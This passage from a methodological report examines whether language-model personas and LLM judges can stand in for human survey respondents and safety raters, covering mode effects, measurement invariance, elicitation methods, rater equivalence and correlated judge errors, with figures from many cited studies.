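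Statistical checks can understate this uncertainty. Occhipinti and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.048 for the loss of 0.033 among Black raters, based on repeatedly redrawing each text's raters within each group. Where a text has only one Black rater, every redraw returns the same person, so the texts with the least evidence add no uncertainty to the interval. The true interval is probably wider. The shortage of raters also weakens findings of no difference, including the one by Xu and colleagues, because a real gap could easily go unnoticed.

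Collecting ratings of more texts from the same people doesn't solve the problem. Somebody who is unusually strict about one comment tends to be strict about the next, so 20 people who each rate 1,000 comments still provide only 20 people's standards. To find out whether a persona represents a group, an evaluator has to recruit more members of that group without favouring, for example, the young and well educated.

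## How the way of asking changes the answer

A persona's rating depends on both whom the prompt describes and how the evaluator collects the rating. A model can pick one option, write a paragraph for someone to score, or give a percentage for every option, and these methods can produce quite different results for the same group. People's answers to surveys also vary with how they are collected, which survey researchers call the mode effect. They have studied it closely because polling has moved from interviews to web forms, which cost less but don't always give the same results.

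### Why people answer differently in different modes

People talking to an interviewer tend to understate their drinking and drug use and overstate how much they give to charity. This is called social desirability bias. Shame is one cause, but people also avoid answers that could make the conversation awkward, such as telling a stranger how much they dislike a politician.

An interviewer also helps by holding people's attention and explaining confusing questions. Someone alone at a screen can rush. Survey researchers call low-effort answering "satisficing", in which a person stops at the first answer that seems good enough. Typical signs are choosing "don't know", staying near the middle of every scale, or giving every item the same rating. The last of these is one reason the DICES team dropped some of its raters.

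Low effort also helps explain why the order of the options matters. People who read a list tend to settle on an early option, while those who hear it over the telephone tend to favour the last options because they remember them best (the recency effect).

The format of the options matters too. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, cites a 2006 experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which people endorsed more items when they answered yes or no to each one than when they ticked all that applied. Raters would therefore probably have given fewer unsafe verdicts on a tick-all-that-apply version of the DICES questionnaire.

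### Evidence from records and from random assignment

As with proxy reports, a difference between two survey modes doesn't show which answers are closer to the truth. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) checked answers against university records. They randomly assigned recent graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and asked about matters such as their grades. Graduates admitted more unflattering facts on the web than to an interviewer, and their answers matched the records better. The automated system came in between. Graduates' real records also influenced which questions they found sensitive, so the same question can put pressure on only some respondents.

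Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web*, published in 2015, covered far more topics but had no records to check answers against. In summer 2014, Pew randomly assigned members of its national panel to a telephone interview (1,494 people) or a web form (1,509) and asked both groups the same 60 questions. The median difference between the groups' answers was 5 percentage points, and the largest was 18.

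| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| "Very satisfied" with family life | 62% | 44% |
| "Very satisfied" with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face "a lot" of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| "Very unfavorable" view of Hillary Clinton (Republicans) | 36% | 53% |

Most of the largest differences fit social desirability bias or a wish to avoid friction. But a topic's sensitivity doesn't reliably predict a mode effect. People rated their general happiness the same way in both modes, even though they described their family lives very differently from one mode to the other. Reports of what they had done the day before didn't differ either.

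Some differences came from the form itself. The web version offered "Never heard of/Not sure" when it asked about politicians, while telephone interviewers accepted that answer but didn't suggest it. As a result, 40% of web respondents didn't rate Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid, compared with 31% on the telephone. The extra option made no difference for famous politicians such as Clinton.

People also gave more middling answers by telephone. When Pew asked people to rate Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45% of telephone respondents chose a number between 34 and 66, compared with 36% on the web. The way people are asked can therefore make their ratings bunch together even when their opinions haven't changed. Pew found little sign of low-effort answering or recency effects, but its questions were well tested and its panel members had practice, so we can't infer much from the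 experiment about tired raters working through hundreds of chatbot replies.

### Separating who answers from how they answer

Suppose 60% of younger people and 30% of older people find a chatbot's reply offensive. If a telephone survey's sample is 80% older people and a web survey's is 80% younger people, 36% of the telephone sample and 54% of the web sample will find the reply offensive. This 18-point gap is as large as any in Pew's experiment, but it comes entirely from the samples' different ages, since nobody answered differently because of the survey mode.

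*Mode effects in mixed-mode economic surveys* (Hsu and McFall, 2015) treats selection (who answers in each mode) and mode effects (how the mode changes answers) as separate sources of difference. Random assignment removes selection differences, which is why Pew Research Center used only panel members who normally answered online and could have taken part in either mode. A pollster who switched to the web at the time would have changed both the sample and the mode, because many Americans lacked reliable internet access (Pew Research Center, *Methods can matter*, 2015). Weighting by age or education helps only if those characteristics account for the difference in opinion.

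Even when people are randomly assigned to a telephone interview or a form, the people who respond can differ between the two groups, since some who would have filled in a form hang up on an interviewer. If graduates with poor grades refuse to be interviewed, the telephone sample looks more successful without anyone lying. The university records were also valuable because they covered the people who refused, which lets researchers detect this difference.

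Survey methodologists group these problems under total survey error, a framework that separates errors in whom a survey represents from errors in what it measures. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, applies the framework to the use of AI in surveys. For a synthetic rater, the choice of personas can cause errors of representation, while the wording of the request and the form of the answer can cause errors of measurement.

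### Measurement invariance

Changing the survey mode does little harm to comparisons between groups if it shifts every group's answers by the same amount. But on Pew's question about discrimination against Black people, Black and White respondents' answers shifted in opposite directions. Among White respondents, 50% said by telephone that Black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 37% on the web. Among Black respondents, the figures were 71% and 86%. The gap between the groups was 21 points by telephone and 49 points on the web. Across all respondents, the telephone figure was 10 points higher than the web figure, so adding 10 points to every web result would move the figure for Black respondents even further from their telephone result.

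Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. It holds when people with the same underlying attitude have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever mode they use or group they belong to. Researchers usually test it on several questions about one attitude, with a model of the form

y = τ + λη + ε

Here y is the answer to one question, η is the attitude behind the answers to all the questions, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, τ (the intercept) is the answer of someone whose attitude is 0, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Configural invariance means the same questions reflect the same attitude in both modes. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across modes, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. A fair comparison of average scores requires all three.

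Suppose two groups' attitudes towards rude chatbot replies differ by one unit. If people's ratings have a loading of 1, meaning they change by one point per unit of attitude, the groups' average ratings differ by one point. If a synthetic rater's loading is 1.5, its average ratings for the two groups differ by 1.5 points, and adding the same number to all its ratings can't correct both groups. If only its intercept is wrong, all its ratings are too high or too low by the same amount, but the difference between the groups is still correct.

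*Plausible but Not Valid* gave models the same questionnaires in Lithuanian and English, and the answers to each item shifted by 0.26 rating points on average. Answers in the two languages correlated at 0.889, so the models mostly kept the items in the same order but rated them higher or lower. The study had no English-speaking human sample, so it can't show whether people's answers would have shifted as much. It did compare the models' loadings (how strongly each item is tied to the trait being measured) with people's in Lithuanian. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models matched the human pattern no better than chance, as judged by randomly shuffling the items, so an average score from one of those models may not measure engagement at all.

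### Four ways to get an answer from a model

Evaluators commonly use four methods to turn a model's output into a rating:

- reading option probabilities, where software looks up how likely the model is to begin its answer with each option;
- forcing a choice, where software lets the model write only one of the permitted options;
- classifying free text, where the model first answers in its own words and a second request assigns the text to an option;
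- asking for a distribution, where the model writes a percentage for every option.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight versions of these methods using 32 million simulated survey answers. Ten open-weight models played real respondents to four American and German surveys, three of which asked how people had voted. The researchers scored individual predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each party equal weight, so predicting the most popular party for everyone scores badly. For groups, such as women or people from one state, they measured the total variation distance between the simulated and human answer distributions.

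The table shows how three of the methods changed these scores compared with reading option probabilities, after adjusting for differences between models and answer formats. Higher individual scores and lower group errors are better.

| Method | Individual score, US 2016 | Individual score, Germany 2025 | Group error, US 2016 | Group error, Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | +0.148 | +0.218 | +0.045 | −0.287 |
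| Free text, then classification | +0.127 | +0.184 | +0.072 | −0.306 |
| Stated distribution | +0.118 | +0.216 | −0.028 | −0.296 |

All three methods predicted individuals better than option probabilities did in both elections. For groups, they removed a large error in Germany. In the United States, none was significantly better than option probabilities for groups, and classified free text was significantly worse. The results may differ partly because the German question had ten options and the American one had three. Across all four surveys, stated distributions matched groups best, and forced choices were among the best methods for individuals. Asking the model to reason first didn't consistently help.

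Ahnert and colleagues advise against using option probabilities, partly because small models often began their answers with something other than a valid option. Their evidence comes from instruction-tuned models answering political questions, so the advice may not apply to base models, whose probabilities stay closer to the spread of human answers, or to judgments about offence.

Other researchers have also adopted stated distributions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, asks each persona for a distribution and averages the results within each demographic group.

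### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose that 40% of the people with a given profile find a reply offensive, and a model assigns that answer a probability of exactly 40%. If the model always gives the more likely answer, every persona with that profile will rate the reply as not offensive, so the results will omit the 40% who disagree with the majority.

Averaging stated distributions avoids this loss. If persona i gives option k the probability pᵢₖ, the estimate for a group of N personas is

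(p₁ₖ + p₂ₖ + … + pₙₖ) / N

where n = N. In the example the estimate is 40%. A forced choice replaces each persona's probabilities with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others before averaging.

Doudkin measured the loss on questions that let people choose several answers. Models played 500 personas, each with four demographic attributes. In separate requests, they either listed the options that applied to the persona or gave the probability of each one. The three main surveys covered media use, recent life events and important political issues. Counting each option once per model, no persona listed 66 of the 128 options. With two of five models, no American persona reported visiting an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. With two of three models, no German persona named immigration as an important issue, although 23% of real Germans did.

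On the life-events question, the average error per option ranged across models from 8.8 to 11.8 percentage points with lists and from 2.2 to 5.3 with probabilities. Lowering the temperature for lists to match that used for probabilities hardly changed the difference. A safety evaluator who asks synthetic raters to list every harm in a conversation could get similar errors, because a harm that a fifth of people notice might never appear on any list.

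Probabilities did worse than lists when the models' answers broke a rule in the question. The German survey allowed at most two issues, so the percentages across all issues should have totaled no more than 200. The total was 192 for people, but 620 and 760 for two of the three models. Those models' errors were 10 and 20 points larger with probabilities than with lists. After Doudkin scaled the totals down to what the question allowed, probabilities were more accurate than lists by 13 and 10 points.

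Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, tested the same choice with more detailed personas. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the company surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and had an AI interviewer question them at length. It then asked a model either to estimate the overall distribution of answers with no information about the participants or to play each participant, sometimes with the interview transcript in the prompt.

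Asking a model to play 996 people from their demographic details produced roughly three times the error of asking it for a single estimate of the whole distribution. The personas tended to give the stereotyped, most common answer for their profile. Using interview transcripts halved the loss of variance, but the error was still higher than that of the single estimate. Asking each persona for a distribution instead of one answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. If that reduction applies to the tripled error, the error is still 1.6 to 2 times that of the single estimate. No method was as accurate as a second sample of people.

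One of the least accurate methods for estimating the distribution of answers was also among the best at identifying the most popular answer. The example of the 40% who object shows how this can happen. If every persona gives the majority view, the minority disappears from the results, but the most popular answer stays the same. Research Live reports these results as ratios, which don't show whether the best method was accurate enough for a particular use.

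Doudkin found the same advantage for a direct estimate. Asking a model what share of the population would choose each option, without a persona, gave an average error of 6.27 points, compared with 12.39 for personas that made lists. The direct estimate had the lower error in all nine comparisons. Probabilities from personas had a slightly lower error than the direct estimate, 5.34 points, after he adjusted them to the question's rules. But all these national results were public, so the models may have partly memorized them. For three narrow demographic groups with unpublished results, neither the personas nor the direct estimate was more accurate than repeating the national figures.

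### Turning free text into a rating

Semantic similarity rating lets a model answer in its own words without asking any language model for a number. Software compares the text with example answers, called anchors, one for each point on the scale. PyMC Labs, a data science consultancy, developed the method with Colgate-Palmolive and tested it on 57 surveys about personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. Suchecki and Florès report that it ranked products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability people achieve when asked twice. Its distributions scored above 0.85 for similarity to the human ones, where 1 means identical.

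Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, describes a version for five-point scales. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the answer into a vector r and the anchors into vectors a₁ to a₅. The similarity between the answer and each anchor is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sᵢ = (r · aᵢ) / (‖r‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

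These similarities lie close together, even when the anchors express opposite opinions. For the answer "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need", they ranged only from 0.812 to 0.895. The method therefore stretches them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then turns the stretched values tᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(tᵢ/τ) / (exp(t₁/τ) + … + exp(t₅/τ))

This τ is a temperature, unrelated to the intercept in the invariance model. A low value concentrates the probability on the closest anchor. The final rating is the average of the scale points weighted by these probabilities, then rounded. In the example, the anchor for a rating of 3 had a stretched value of 1, and the next closest had 0.31. With τ at 0.2, that rating gets more than 90% of the probability.

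The spread of the distribution depends partly on the researcher's settings. If τ were 1, the same answer would put less than 40% of the probability on a rating of 3. The stretching step also always sets the closest anchor to 1, so even an irrelevant answer could receive a confident rating. A realistic spread is therefore good evidence of human-like disagreement only if the researcher chose the settings using data other than the test data.

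Vera Pichardo is concerned about circularity, because evaluators often ask a model to write an answer and then ask the same model to score it. In an experiment with 345 cases, the error variance was 0.21 when a language model gave the numeric rating and 0.87 with semantic similarity rating. The model's ratings also tended to err in one direction. When GPT-4o scored text that Claude had written, the error variance was almost as low, so the effect doesn't come from a model scoring its own writing.

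The experiment compares two ways of scoring text and doesn't include ratings by people, so it can't show that numeric ratings vary only a quarter as much as human ratings. A small error variance isn't necessarily a fault either, since a more accurate rater would also have one. In a separate test on 69 texts, Claude gave exactly the expected rating to 87% of them and GPT-4o to 83%, compared with about two-thirds for semantic similarity rating. Vera Pichardo therefore recommends the similarity method for its independence from the model that wrote the text, not for its accuracy.

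Whether this trade-off is worthwhile can depend on what is being estimated. In the consumer surveys, similarity rating reproduced the distribution of people's responses better than asking a model to score its own text, but that doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know what one particular answer means.

### The order of the options

In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave dozens of models questions from the American Community Survey and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over random orderings of the options, the answers were split almost evenly among them.

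Surveys of people routinely randomise the order of the answer options, which balances out a small bias and leaves people's opinions intact. With a model, little information may be left once the bias is averaged out. Suppose a judge gives 70% of its probability to option A regardless of its content. When asked whether a reply is safe, it gives "safe" 70% if that option comes first and 30% if it comes second. The average is 50%, which looks like a divided public but contains no information about the reply.

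Tjuatja and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models react to question wording and option order as people do. They changed questions in ways known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options or replacing "allow" with "forbid". The models' answers generally didn't change the way people's do. Typing errors, which make little difference to people, also changed the models' answers. An evaluator therefore can't use a model to find out how a new questionnaire would bias human raters.

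Later tests suggest that the effect depends heavily on the method and on model size. Ahnert and colleagues presented each question with the options in the original or reverse order, and with or without letter labels. They measured agreement between the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The models in the largest group have 32 to 70 billion parameters.

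| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Forced choice | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classification | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Stated distribution | 0.07 | 0.60 |

Larger models were far more self-consistent, except when the researchers read their option probabilities. Kappa was lower when models stated a distribution over the options than when they had to choose one, perhaps because kappa depends only on the top answer, which can change when a probability shifts from 51% to 49%. High agreement also doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

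The framing of a request still changes the answers newer models give. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) had three models play younger and older Europeans under several framings of the prompt. For France, the age gap from one model, Terra, was 0.50 under one framing and −0.82 under another, so the age group that appeared lonelier depended on the framing. For Italy, the direction stayed the same for all three models, but Terra's gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. Averaging over framings gives a single figure but doesn't show which framing, if any, is right.

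### Where the comparison with survey modes fails

A private web form can get a graduate to report her grades more accurately because she knows what they were. A persona has no grades or private opinions for a better method to uncover. When two methods give different answers, an evaluator can only compare how close each comes to what people say.

Changing the method can also change what the answer describes. People report on themselves whether they answer by telephone or on the web, but a persona describes an individual when it picks one option and a group when it gives percentages. Doudkin makes a similar distinction between an answer someone gave and a tendency to give it. A persona might give four options 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, yet choose the first every time it has to pick one. So a better group estimate doesn't show that the personas have become more realistic individuals.

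Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because an evaluator can put the same persona through every method in separate requests, with no memory carried over and no dropouts. The respondents then stay the same while the method changes. This advantage disappears if a model's earlier answers are used to select which personas get the next question. In one of Doudkin's additional tests, only personas who had said they used social media went on to a question about it. Depending on the model, that was 324, 449 or 482 of the 500, so the models answered the question for different sets of personas.

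The human answers used to evaluate a model also vary with how the survey is conducted. If a model estimated that 53% of Americans are very satisfied with their family life, its estimate would be 9 points below Pew's telephone result and 9 points above its web result. An evaluator has to decide which result the model should match. Safety ratings require the same choice, because the DICES verdicts also depend on the design of the questionnaire.

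## When a synthetic rater estimates a group's view better than a few people do

The alternative to a model is usually three to five human raters per item rather than a large survey, and so few people can miss a group's view by a wide margin. Amin and colleagues make the strongest case for using a model in that situation. They argue that a model's estimate of how a group would judge a comment can be closer to the truth than the judgments of several group members.

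Their argument applies to one estimand, the group's mean judgment. For a comment x and a group g, they write it as

f*(x, g) = E[Y(x)]

where Y(x) is the judgment of a randomly chosen member of g, scored 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. The mean is then the share of the group who find the comment toxic. A member's own verdict, an outsider's guess and a model's percentage are all imperfect estimates of that share, so we can compare them by how far they usually miss. Belonging to the group doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A woman can report her own reaction perfectly and still reveal little about how many other women share it.

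### Bias, variance and shared errors

Suppose an evaluator averages k estimates. Each one has the same bias μ, plus a random error with variance V. The random errors may be correlated, for example because the annotators grew up in the same culture or the models learned from the same text. If the correlation between any two errors is γ, the variance of the average combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

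[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so collecting more estimates of the same kind can't remove the bias or the floor, γV, that the shared errors create.

Suppose 40% of a group finds a comment toxic. If a verdict of "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, one randomly chosen member's verdict has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Verdicts from randomly chosen members are unbiased, and their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose also that a model's estimates of that percentage are 20 percentage points too high on average, with a variance of 0.01. The model's expected squared error is then 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05.

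| Estimate | Expected squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 direct label | 0.24 | 49 points |
| 5 direct labels | 0.048 | 22 points |
| 50 direct labels | 0.0048 | 7 points |
| Model, asked once | 0.05 | 22 points |
| Model, average of unlimited repeats | 0.04 | 20 points |

The model's estimate is about as accurate as one from five direct labels (0.24/0.05 = 4.8), but its squared error is about ten times that of fifty labels. Repeating the question hardly helps, because the bias remains. Even if the errors in the model's repeated answers are uncorrelated, their average is never more accurate than six labels.

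The comparison also depends on how much people disagree. If only 5% of the group finds a comment toxic, one direct label has an expected squared error of 0.0475, slightly better than the same model's 0.05. The model is therefore most useful on divisive comments. But Hu and colleagues found that post-training made models' estimates of human answers worse on divisive questions, so the model's bias may also be larger on those comments.

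### Testing models against direct labels

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. Members of each target group rated how toxic they themselves found a comment, and the researchers treated the share who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" as the true value. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment. Other people, the perspective-takers, estimated what percentage of a group would find the comment toxic. Models answered the same question with the same definitions. Neither the models nor the perspective-takers saw the direct ratings.

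For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than one human perspective-taker's estimate. The human estimates varied much more and were too low on average. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from women. A model could therefore match the human labels that developers commonly treat as the standard. But some models did worse than the human perspective-takers, and a larger model wasn't always better.

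These results concern one comment at a time, but a developer often wants an average over a whole test set. Random errors in direct labels largely cancel across comments, while a model's consistent bias remains. In a separate test, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had an average bias of 9.8 points for women's judgments, which gives a squared error of about 0.0096 for the average across all the comments. About 26 direct labels, each from a different woman on a randomly chosen comment, would be as accurate (0.25/26 ≈ 0.0096). So a model could be as accurate as three direct labels on every comment, or 360 in total, but only as accurate as 26 for the overall average. The base version of the same model had a bias of 0.9 points, although its individual estimates had about 33 times the variance. Post-training seems to have replaced much of the model's random error with consistent bias.

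### Rater equivalence

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define a model's rater equivalence as the number of people whose combined labels score as well as the model does. They set aside one person's label for each item for scoring. They then draw panels of one, two, three or more people from the remaining raters, combine each panel's labels and plot the average score against panel size. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which this "power curve" reaches the model's score. In their illustration it is 1.96, meaning a panel with two raters for 96% of the items and one for the rest.

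They score against one person at a time because a majority vote exaggerates agreement on subjective questions. Suppose 60% of people find each comment in a set toxic. A classifier that always answers "toxic" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but with the majority of three random people 65% of the time. As the panel grows, the classifier's measured accuracy approaches 100%, even though 40% of people disagree with each answer.

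Resnick and colleagues also warn that combining the human labels badly makes a model look better than it is. Amin and colleagues' comparison has this weakness because they simply average the direct labels. With one label, that average is always 0% or 100%, which is rarely a sensible estimate of a group's view.

Suppose the share of people who find a comment toxic is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The simple average of k labels then has an expected squared error of 1/(6k). Guessing 50% for every comment has an expected squared error of 1/12, the same as averaging two labels. A better method starts from 50% and adjusts the estimate using the labels. If s of k people find the comment toxic, the best estimate is (s + 1)/(k + 2), with an expected squared error of 1/(6(k + 2)). One label used this way is as good as a simple average of three, and three are as good as a simple average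 of five. A model worth three to five labels by the first method is therefore worth only one to three by the second. The exact reduction will differ for real comments, which won't be spread this evenly, but better use of the human labels can only lower the model's rater equivalence.

An advertising study found a similar figure. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to rate how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 points in chatbot replies, for 310 ratings each, and had models rate the same placements. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the average human rating, and 29 of the 36 people correlated less well with the average of everyone else's ratings. Yet GPT-5's rater equivalence was only about two, because any one person's ratings reflect a lot of individual taste, and averaging two people's ratings removes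 enough of it to match the model.

That result covers only the order of the placements, not the level of the ratings. The participants were also fairly uniform, all in China and with at least some college education.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various behaviours were, such as laughing at a job interview or eating in church. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating were off by 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 9, a smaller error than that of any participant's ratings. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own opinions while the model was predicting the average, so anyone who honestly disagreed with most people counted as inaccurate. The researchers reply that a judgment of appropriateness is largely a report of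 a shared norm. That is plausible for eating in church, but less so for whether a joke is hurtful. Amin and colleagues' comparison of models with human perspective-takers is fairer, because both had the same task.

### Why people misjudge other groups

People in the toxicity experiment estimated the views of another gender less accurately than those of their own, while the error of the model GPT-OSS 120B stayed fairly stable across groups. Amin and colleagues explain this by dividing bias into two parts. One is a distorted picture of who belongs to the group, and the other is a distortion in turning that picture into a number. If the parts are a and b, the squared bias is

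(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Suppose a man is estimating how many women would object to a comment about harassment. He thinks mainly of women he knows, who are unusually hard to offend, and this lowers his estimate by 10 points. He then judges the comment by his own higher threshold, which lowers it by another 10. The squared bias is 0.04, and half of that comes from the term 2ab. Amin and colleagues suggest that this compounding is weaker in models, because what a model has learned about a group comes mainly from pretraining, while how it answers comes from post-training and the prompt. The two errors may then have opposite signs and partly cancel.

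The experiment supports the pattern better than the explanation. The increase in error was largest when women predicted men's judgments and smaller when men predicted women's, which is the case used in the example. The researchers also didn't measure the two parts of the bias separately, so they can't show that the parts compound. The errors would also be larger if people started from their own answers, as Lee and colleagues suggest human proxies do.

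### When reasoning replaces prediction with a rule

Letting a model reason before it answers can make its estimate worse. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning that several models produced while estimating non-binary people's judgments. They found that the models often stopped predicting those judgments and started applying a definition of toxicity. They call this criterion drift.

One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, reasoning that the insult targeted men and not them. The true figure was 89%. The insult did target men, but the raters had apparently reacted to the hostility of the whole comment.

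Drift sometimes reduces the error. On average, 63% of non-binary raters found a comment toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79%, and reasoning lowered its estimates towards the true figure. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano estimated slightly too low without reasoning, at 61% and 59%, so the same downward shift made them less accurate. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an answer that looks more careful is more accurate. The evidence for drift comes from a preliminary reading of the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they reached their answers.

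Other changes to the prompt can also help one model and harm another. Adding definitions of toxicity generally made the GPT-OSS models more accurate, but adding three examples with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

### Why more models add little

If one model is worth a few people, a panel of models might seem to be worth many. The formula shows why this fails when the models make the same mistakes. Setting γV + (1 − γ)V/k equal to V/n gives the number of independent judges, n, that k correlated judges are worth:

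n = k / (1 + (k − 1)γ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

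Both of those papers measure errors against reference labels, but the same problem appears in estimates of public opinion. When Strimling and colleagues compared four models from three companies, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Three of the four greatly underestimated how appropriate people find reading in church, perhaps because they didn't associate it with reading hymns and scripture. In the advertising study, too, averaging several model judges helped only modestly, whereas adding people to a panel improved it substantially.

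Amin and colleagues found that mixing models from different families reduced error consistently but only slightly, and the mixture was often less accurate than the best single model. Adding more people to estimate the group's view also stopped helping after the first few, because their estimates shared errors too. Direct labels from randomly chosen members of the group don't have this limit, because members report their own views and so share no error about what other people think.

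### Small groups and other estimands

The case for replacing human raters with a model is weaker when the group is small or narrowly defined. On DICES-350, all 16 models that Amin and colleagues tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. The researchers suggest that models have less evidence about such groups, or that the evidence they have is mostly stereotypes.

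Some of the extra error may come from the human data. DICES-350 has only 45 Black and Latine raters, and that count includes men and people without a degree, so the average for the narrowest group comes from very few people. Because the same people rated every conversation, a few unusually strict raters would make the model look consistently biased. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though, because several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men without education beyond high school, which also shrank the sample.

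The non-binary results have a similar problem. With about 15 direct raters per comment, the "true" value for an evenly divided comment has a sampling variance of roughly 0.017, compared with 0.005 for about 55 women. Models had slightly higher error for non-binary people's judgments, but the difference in sampling variance alone could explain that.

A model can also estimate each group's average well without predicting where groups disagree. For every comment, Amin and colleagues subtracted one group's true share from another's, then correlated these differences with the ones people or models had predicted. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human perspective-takers judging their own group, and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the reasoning models. For women and men, people had no clear advantage. Even the human correlation of 0.31 is weak, leaving about 90% of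 the variation in the differences unexplained. The p-values for the three models were between 0.02 and 0.03, but with 19 models in the comparison, chance alone might produce about one result below 0.05.

The comparison with direct labels also applies only to the mean, not to other estimands such as one person's rating or the correlation between items. Five direct labels provide a little information about those if the evaluator records who gave them, but one percentage from a model provides none. Asking the model to play individuals instead reintroduces variance compression and subgroup distortion.

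### Judges that apply their own safety standard

All the estimates so far assume that the model is predicting what people would say. Safety judges often aren't doing this, and may not even apply the standard in their instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on requests that professional annotators had labelled. Removing the safety policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The judges may have learned a similar policy in training, so ordinary tests of agreement with people can't show whether they use the one in the prompt.

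The researchers therefore changed the policy. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support resources. On a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests, these revisions should have changed more than 15% of the judges' verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

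When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into "1" and "2" under the same rules, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. The judges could therefore apply at least some of the new rules that they had failed to apply when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe". An evaluator who puts a country's or community's standard in the prompt could get back the standard the model learned in training instead. The study tested verdicts under written policies, so it doesn't show that a model asked for a percentage would make the same mistake, although criterion drift suggests that it sometimes does.

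Judges can also apply an unchanged rubric differently than people do. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations conducted by AI voice agents. The judges recorded far fewer safety events than the annotators did. The safety scores in the table measure how consistently an agent asked the customer to confirm, so 1 is the safest score.

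| | Human annotator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: confirmed before irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: asked for confirmation when required | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Retail: confirmed before irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: asked for confirmation when required | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The human column comes from one annotator, but the other two also gave telecom scores of at least 0.78. Under Singh and colleagues' definitions, a high score means that the agent behaved safely, so the results imply that the judges were stricter about safety than people were, although the paper concludes the opposite. A developer who trusted the judges would have thought that the telecom agents usually skipped a confirmation that they in fact nearly always requested.

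Singh and colleagues trace part of the gap to calls that an agent should hand over to a person, such as when a customer's SIM card is locked. The judges sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky task and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job. The judges and annotators agreed closely on other measures, such as whether the agent wasted turns. A judge that agrees with annotators on most of a rubric can therefore still be unreliable on the safety items.

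### Accuracy and the right to be asked

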